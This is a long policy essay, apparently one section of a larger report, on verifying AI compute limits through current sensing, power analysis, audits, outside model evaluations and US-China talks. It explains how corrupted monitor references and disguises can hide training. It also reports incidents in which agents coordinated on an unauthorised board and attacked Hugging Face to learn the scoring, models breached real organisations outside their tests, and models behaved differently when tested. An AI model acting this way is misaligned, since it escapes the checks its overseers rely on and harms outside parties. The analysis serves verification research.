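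A corrupted reference works like a false baseline declaration. If inspectors had accepted a banned missile as a permitted type in their first count, they would have compared missiles with a false standard on every later visit and found nothing wrong. Similarly, months without an alarm from a tool with a corrupted reference would be no evidence of compliance. Warhead inspectors have the same problem with the first warhead they accept as genuine.

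Inspectors can test whether a monitor detects training by running some themselves and checking whether the monitor flags it. The monitor that had missed all 188 episodes flagged only 0.17% of ordinary training, while a working one flagged 100%, so a single test would have exposed it. The monitor corrupted by the 90 seconds of training would have passed, because it still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training. Inspectors therefore need to run training that resembles permitted work as closely as a cheater's would.

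Better references also create more opportunities for tampering. In a rough check, Kimpson built a reference from about four minutes of decode on one day, and it flagged 29% of decode from other days. He therefore advises recording over several sessions, but inspectors would have to make sure no training was running during each one.

### What one alarm in 8.8 hours would mean

One false alarm every 8.8 hours, or about 2.7 a day, would be tolerable for one chip, but a large data centre has tens of thousands of chips. The figures in the table apply if every chip has its own sensor, all chips raise false alarms at the same average rate, and inspectors treat each alarm separately.

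| Chips monitored | False alarms a day at the observed rate | False alarms a day at the highest plausible rate during decode |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 151 |
| 8 (a typical server) | 22 | 1,210 |
| 10,000 | 27,200 | 1.5 million |

The last column is needed because the chip was idle for about 95% of those 8.8 hours, and the only alarm came while it was idle. The test covered less than half an hour of decode, and the monitor raised no alarm in that time. For so short a test, Kimpson gives a 95% upper limit of 6.3 alarms an hour. The true rate for a busy chip could be close to zero or high enough to make the monitor useless.

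For 10,000 chips to produce only one false alarm a day, each would have to average 27 years between false alarms. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate was that low, testers would need about 30,000 chip-days without a false alarm, for example 1,000 chips for a month.

Inspectors could respond to far fewer false alarms by ignoring isolated alarms, since a large training run uses many chips at once. If each chip gives a false alarm 0.1% of the time, the upper end of the estimate for idle time, about ten of 10,000 chips would be giving one at any moment, and 100 at once would almost never happen by chance. But this holds only if the chips raise false alarms independently. A software update or a new model could change the current in every chip in the building at once, and the monitor would falsely report a huge hidden training run. Testing one chip cannot show how often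 that would happen.

### The pilots at Amodo and Lucid Computing

Two companies are building larger trials, both described in Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is preparing to pilot recomputation on a rack of H200s. The pilot combines network taps with DiFR, which checks a model's outputs against a rerun. The firm is also working on power analysis and ways to wipe a chip's memory.

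Lucid Computing, a startup, runs a testbed of H100 server racks inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team tries to defeat the monitoring. The red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes its results, including negative ones. This means the company doesn't choose the attacks, which largely determine how hard the test is. The arrangement is better than in most of the warhead exercises, where the hosts had no incentive to cheat well.

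Amodo describes what the two companies are building but gives no detection rates, false-alarm rates or list of attacks that succeeded. Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* offers researchers free access to another site, in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their findings. That site has one cabinet installed, and the company does not guarantee that it will contain AI chips.

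Outside assessments are general and fairly cautious. *AViD Workshop 2026* concludes that many of the approaches are not yet ready to deploy at scale, although advances in several fields are making stronger checks feasible. The workshop's organisers want the field to grow and advertised research grants and jobs at both companies, so they had no obvious reason to understate the field's progress. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, Cankaya writes that the development of technical demonstrations is still in its infancy.

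Kimpson's current-sensing experiment is the closest thing to an outside result from either company's equipment. He works at the University of Melbourne and used a chip and sensor that Amodo provided. He published his data and code, so others can check the analysis. But because he tested current sensing, his results don't show how well Amodo's recomputation pilot works.

### Auditing how a company uses its compute

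Auditors could also apply compute accounting to a single company, relying on its records instead of sensors. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies slow down by moving compute away from work that makes models more capable. In their example, such work falls from 66% of a company's compute to 20%, and serving customers takes 51%. The company would have to show that it had made the change:

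- It logs every job with the chips, time, user, model and data involved.
- It converts different chips to a common unit, estimates idle time, and classifies each job by whether it improves capabilities.
- It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of, say, 30 random projects that it classed as unrelated to capabilities.
- An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

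If 10% of the compute in that last class went to improving capabilities, a sample of 30 drawn in proportion to compute would have a 96% chance of including a misclassified project. If only 2% did, the chance would be 45%. Auditors would also have to recognise the project, which may be difficult. Dean and Larsen say they have no precise definition of capabilities work, and they would count safety research as capabilities work if it also makes models more capable. They worry most about misclassification and computing done outside the company. They want false reports to carry legal liability, which might push chief executives and boards to check their own staff.

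They argue that the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think additional auditing could hold the error to about 6%, but this is their estimate of how well the system would withstand attacks, not the result of a trial audit.

Whether 6% is good enough depends on the rule being checked. If the figure means 6% of total compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities work might really be using 26%. That is nearly a third more than it reported but still far below 66%, so the audit would confirm most of the slowdown. The audit would be much less useful for finding a single training run. For a company with the equivalent of a million H100s, 6% is 60,000 chips, which could finish a run of 10²⁵ operations in about two days.

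### From one chip to a data centre

In the current experiment, Kimpson used one small model on one chip and did not test a probe shared by several chips. A commercial operator would run many models under changing demand, and inspectors would have to record every kind of permitted work. Nobody knows how the cost of those recordings or the number of false alarms would grow as the work became more varied.

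Training could also be easier to detect at large scale, because thousands of chips computing and pausing together make a site's power use rise and fall enough to concern grid operators. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) designed a method that tracks this rhythm as it speeds up and slows down. Using one meter for the whole site would also avoid the false alarms that add up when each chip is monitored separately. When the operator didn't try to hide training, the method detected at least 96% of it in five-minute recordings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. Only one of the eight disguises tested defeated the method, hiding training in up to 73% of the recordings. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of the runs that used this disguise. In small trials, the disguise raised the compute needed for training to between nearly two and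 more than three times the usual amount.

These figures all come from simulated power traces. The simulation gave 90% of the power to one main job and assumed that the wiring between the chips and the meter left the signal unchanged. A real site may have several large jobs, or equipment that smooths its power draw for ordinary engineering reasons. Other work with a similar rhythm would also set off an alarm. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measurements from a real site with many chips. A few weeks of power data from one would test their assumptions better than more simulation.

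Small tests are most informative about network taps and recomputation, because a data centre would use many copies of similar equipment. Cankaya reports that workshop participants thought small demonstrations with ordinary components could come close to what a treaty would need. A test on one rack can show whether a tap keeps up with its cable and whether honest reruns match, but not whether thousands of taps cover every cable or whether guards would notice a bypassed one. In an online discussion of his design, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, Cankaya suggests starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until it is possible to verify training. Inference is easier to rerun in small samples, and each verified job would leave less unexplained time for training.

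Tests of current sensing so far show that training leaves a recognisable trace on a single chip, and that a bad reference can hide it. They do not give detection or false-alarm rates for a data centre, and none of these methods covers undeclared sites. A government could reasonably cite the tests as grounds for funding a trial on a thousand chips, with real customers' work and a red team free to adapt, but not yet as evidence that a rival's data centre had done no training.

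## Outside evaluators in AI companies and the first government talks

Some AI companies already let outsiders test their models, and these tests are the closest thing AI has to inspection practice. These outsiders study how a model behaves, whereas a treaty inspector would need to know what a government's chips had computed. Still, the evaluators have had to settle several of the same questions, including who lets them in, what they may see and who decides what the public learns.

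### Access by invitation

METR, a non-profit research organisation in California, measures what AI models can do without human help. Developers often choose to give it a model to test before release. For its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5, METR also received records of the model's reasoning and background information that OpenAI does not publish. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. METR noted that none of its other published reports had needed such approval.

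The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, but it too depends on companies agreeing to supply their models. This voluntary access can be extensive. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the institute tested OpenAI's flagship model before release, with the company's cyber misuse filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its task through software they relied on, without being asked to. The rate for an earlier model was 6.3%. An ordinary customer could hardly have measured this, because the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

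The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have agreed to let CAISI evaluate advanced models. The agreements are voluntary, and CAISI cannot stop a release.

The US government has disrupted CAISI's work. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, after four days because he had worked for Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations while the administration put a new executive order into effect. That order encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to certain models before release. National security agencies will decide which models qualify with a secret test of cyber skills, since a public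 threshold might reveal what American cyber operators can do. Secrecy also makes the test harder to prepare for, but outsiders will not know what a model has passed.

| Evaluator | What it can see | Who can refuse access | Who decides what the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Models before release, sometimes with records of their reasoning | The company | METR, within its confidentiality agreements, though OpenAI had to approve the GPT-5 report |
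| UK AI Security Institute | Models before release, sometimes without safeguards | The company | The institute, which publishes selected results |
| CAISI | Advanced models, under voluntary agreements | The company | The US administration |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Anthropic's models, in a Top Secret setting | Anthropic | The US government, which keeps the tests classified |

The last of these has the longest record of classified testing. Since April 2024 it has checked whether Anthropic's models could help someone build a nuclear or radiological weapon. The results stayed secret, but the tests also led it to work with Anthropic on software that recognises dangerous nuclear questions. Other developers are learning the method through an industry body.

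### METR investigates the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. On 26 August, OpenAI and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports on the attack. METR called its report *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined an attack, which METR judged was mainly meant to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked rather than to steal the answers.

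The message counts are firmer evidence than the judgement about motive, because anyone with the same records could repeat the count. Investigators judging motive have to interpret what the agents wrote and did, and a model's account of its own reasons can be incomplete or wrong.

OpenAI had run the evaluation, so METR needed the company's cooperation to study the agents' messages and reasoning. METR also had little time. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack of 11–13 July, and an investigation that began then would have had at most 37 days before publication.

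METR was reconstructing an attack that others had already discovered. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. The investigation was therefore more like the IAEA's work on South Africa's old operating records than the monitoring at the Votkinsk gate. Such investigators can check whether the records agree with one another, but they may not notice if some are missing.

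The victim of a break-in has records that can be compared with the company's. Nobody outside would have a second set of records of a secret training run, or a reason to complain about it, because it has no victim. Inspectors of a rival's data centre would therefore need records that were made before anyone suspected a violation and that the host could not alter.

### When the test does the damage

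In a 30 July disclosure reported by Anadolu Agency, Anthropic said that three of its models had also breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April. A malicious software package from one model, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems outside the test. By 9 September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

Independent evaluators had trouble too. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong (2026) notes that the UK institute reported 19 unauthorised actions by agents running on Anthropic and OpenAI models during controlled cyber evaluations. The actions caused no known harm.

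Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks to revise its procedures, according to its 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. It later resumed the evaluations. During the halt, outsiders could learn less about the models' cyber skills just when the incidents had given them more reason to ask. But a known fault in a test is a good reason to stop it, and a check before each test can catch misconfiguration.

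New START's inspections were paused during the pandemic and never resumed, because restarting them required two hostile governments to agree. Anthropic could restart its evaluations without a rival's consent, so their quick resumption is weak evidence that AI inspections between states would resume after an interruption.

The incidents also give host governments a reasonable objection to inspection. If an American test agent escaped from a Chinese data centre during an inspection, Chinese officials might take it for a cyberattack, and the Americans would struggle to prove it was an accident. Inspectors checking compute should avoid bringing agents. A current probe or a network tap that can only receive data would be much easier for the host to accept.

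### Two pledges, an accord and a law

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026).

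Evaluators embedded in an AI company could see much that someone testing only a finished model would miss, such as training runs in progress and models the company never releases. But if the company alone writes the rules, it can choose the evaluators, limit what they see and end the arrangement. The American team at Votkinsk, by contrast, worked under rules that both governments had agreed on.

In September, the two companies announced that they would provide access. For this to count as a completed inspection, there would have to be at least a named evaluator, a question to answer, access to the evidence and a finding that the company could not suppress.

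The White House accord of 29 September, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is also a voluntary promise with no legal force. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". Even a diligent auditor might show only that a company follows its own controls, which could be weak.

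Under the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from companies that supply general-purpose AI models in Europe. If the documents are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a serious risk, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to fine a company that refuses access up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

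Companies can decline an invitation from METR without legal penalty, but refusing the Commission could be expensive. The Commission's power is a form of safeguards, and it would not give the Commission access to a secret government project in China or the United States. The existence of a power also doesn't show how well it works. For example, the IAEA never used its power to inspect undeclared sites before 1991.

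### From Geneva to Shenzhen

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because the generalist diplomats and White House officials who ran the talks had neither the technical knowledge nor the authority to deal with advanced models.

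The current talks grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of their regular economic consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whose department has little experience with AI, led the dialogue. At the White House later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another exchange by November.

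They did not publicly define an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether it would include a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. A commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, 玉渊谭天, reported in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November exchange could define serious risks and set rules for which events to report, how soon, with what information, and what would happen if a government failed to report one. A penalty for not reporting would be an important addition, but enforcing it would require someone to discover the unreported incident first.

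Bessent's plans were milder. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, his government restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). Trump said that at least minimal safeguards were good, but when reporters asked what this meant, he said the two had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz, *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip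 row* reported promises of greater cooperation but no major breakthrough.

The understanding that humans must take part in military decisions also lacks a way to check it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be hard even with inspectors, because someone watching a missile launch from outside cannot tell whether an officer weighed the decision, approved a machine's choice in two seconds or took no part.

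The promised exchange was separate from the Shenzhen summit. On 21 November, United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that both governments had confirmed the exchange for 27 November. On 24 November, before the exchange was due, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in the Chinese news outlet Caixin that the talks turn next to what developers must do before releasing a system.

### Building confidence without checking anything

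Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the dialogue and the incident channel are confidence-building measures rather than arms control. They are voluntary, they restrain neither country's AI development, and they include no verification or enforcement. They are meant to help rivals communicate, so that an accident or misunderstanding is less likely to lead to conflict.

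This is a fair description, but confidence-building measures can include inspections, as those in the Stockholm Document of 1986 did. The AI talks have so far produced something closer to the declarations of good intent that Moscow at first wanted instead of inspections.

A channel could still become useful quickly. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times, imagines AI agents getting into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. It is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion wasn't deliberate. A telephone call would give the victim an explanation but no evidence for it. If the accused government also let the other's experts read the agents' records, as METR did after the Hugging Face attack, that would be a small inspection. The two countries could agree now on which records to keep and who could read them, without limiting anyone's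 AI development.

Asia Society doubts that either government is ready for such work. In Washington, the agencies with authority over AI models often lack the skill to test them, and most people with that skill have no such authority. In Beijing, many agencies have an interest in AI, but none is clearly empowered to evaluate the risks of advanced models. American inspectors arriving in 1988 knew that Soviet officers with orders from Moscow would receive them. An American evaluator today might struggle to identify the right counterpart in Beijing, as might a Chinese evaluator in Washington.

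Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He also thought Trump found it easier to allow talks because he was confident in America's lead. If so, a Chinese advance could weaken American support for the dialogue just when Washington had more reason to want information.

### A Chinese case for verifying before trusting

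Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, argues that cooperation does not have to wait until trust is rebuilt. Arms control during the Cold War used seismometers, satellites and inspectors because neither side trusted the other. Dong thinks AI safety should likewise rely on tests that others can repeat and on records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Modern cryptography could prove some of these facts to an outsider without revealing the model or its data.

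Much of the article criticises American practice. American institutions write most of the standards and apply them to American companies' products, and it is often unclear whether the developer or an outsider carried out a test. Dong argues that when Anthropic first released its Mythos model to selected institutions, access followed political alliances more closely than safety records. Talk of safety can therefore help American companies and justify excluding Chinese ones.

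Part of this is hard to dispute. In 2026 the US Commerce Department used export rules to bar foreign nationals from an Anthropic model, and American officials keep some evaluations secret. When an American report says a model is safe, the Chinese government has little way to check it and did not help design the tests behind it. But the American complaint that Dong describes is also reasonable. Washington did not help design Chinese tests either, and a Chinese company's promise to be safe offers it little reassurance without outside checks.

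Dong's remedy is continuous, independent testing that rival states design together. Dong acknowledges that governments will argue over where to set limits and where the test data come from, that models change quickly, and that models may behave differently when they recognise a test. The last problem resembles a host tidying a plant before inspectors arrive, except that the host may not know its model is behaving differently.

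Dong's proposal is mainly about checking models and their behaviour. Records of what each system ran would help an inspector of compute, but only for systems a government had declared. The proposal would therefore need something like the chip register to cover undeclared systems.

### Practising before there is a treaty

Panda and McKeon propose an exchange among verification experts and want them to prepare now, even if an agreement seems unlikely. They argue that political obstacles have limited nuclear verification more than technical ones, and they expect the same with AI. Experts who already know each other can at least have the technical work ready when the politics change, as American and Soviet weapons scientists did in 1988.

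Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, reach a similar conclusion from an American perspective. They want governments to take steps they would have little reason to regret if the feared risks never appear, including work on verification between parties that distrust each other and diplomacy that keeps cooperation possible. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China, partly for leverage in negotiations. That can conflict with cooperation, since Chinese officials may wonder why they should help test inspection tools for a rival that is trying to widen its lead. Joint trials would have to offer them something in return.

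A government could start with a trial audit of one domestic data centre. The operator would declare a month of work, and a separate team would secretly plant false entries and unregistered chips without telling the auditors how many. The trial would show what share of the planted items the auditors found, how often they accused honest staff and how many days the audit took. The organisers should publish the results, including what the auditors missed.

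A joint experiment could then test the tools between rivals. It might work like this:

1. Each country sets up a small cluster, running publicly available models so that there are few secrets to protect.
2. The visiting team attaches its own instruments, and the host checks that they are safe and collect only what the two sides have agreed.
3. A draw decides which of 40 sessions will contain hidden training. Half of them do, and neutral observers keep the list.
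4. The visitors judge every session before the observers open the list.
5. Both countries publish the same results.

If the visitors found all 20 hidden runs and raised no false alarm in the other 20 sessions, their true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, and their false-alarm rate as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level. They would need to find all of 59 hidden runs to raise the lower limit on detection to 95%. One well-publicised success would therefore prove little about accuracy, though it might persuade politicians to go further, as in 1988.

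The Nvidia H200 would be a practical chip for the first trial. According to TechRadar, it is the most advanced processor Chinese buyers can obtain under approved export licences. It is also the chip in the current-sensing test and in Amodo's pilot. The two teams could compare results on identical hardware without breaking export rules. But Bessent says Chinese companies have ordered few H200s because they are developing their own chips, so a later trial would have to include Chinese processors, which American inspectors know less well.

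The hardest part of a joint trial would be getting the host to try seriously to cheat, because a government planning to evade a future treaty would save its best ways of hiding violations for later. Red teams from other countries would help, since they would have less reason to hold back. Some officials would also fear that joint trials would teach a rival how to defeat the instruments. That risk is real, but the host would have to examine any monitor before letting it in, so one that works only while its method is secret would be a poor basis for a treaty.

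### From testing models to inspecting chips

Voluntary evaluations can teach inspectors a good deal about procedure. Evaluators have learned how to work under confidentiality agreements, what they can learn from a model's reasoning records beyond its answers, and how a badly configured test can harm someone who never agreed to it. Investigations like METR's can also train people to work out from a huge number of messages what thousands of automated agents did. These skills would help inspectors in a data centre that both governments had agreed to inspect.

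The findings carry over much less well. An evaluator who receives a model can discover that it is dangerous, but not how many other models the company has or how much compute went into them. Two models that behave alike may have needed very different amounts of training. Testing the models a country submitted therefore could not establish whether it had kept below a limit of 10²⁵ operations, and even a hundred evaluations that found nothing wrong would barely reduce that doubt.

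The cooperation evaluators get from AI companies is also a poor guide to how a rival state would behave. OpenAI and Anthropic must reassure customers and answer to courts, and they can benefit from an outsider's good opinion. A military laboratory may have none of these reasons to cooperate. Embedded evaluators could practise the inspection that a treaty on training runs would need by checking a company's compute records as well as its models, particularly if someone planted false entries for them to find. The company would still have invited them, however.
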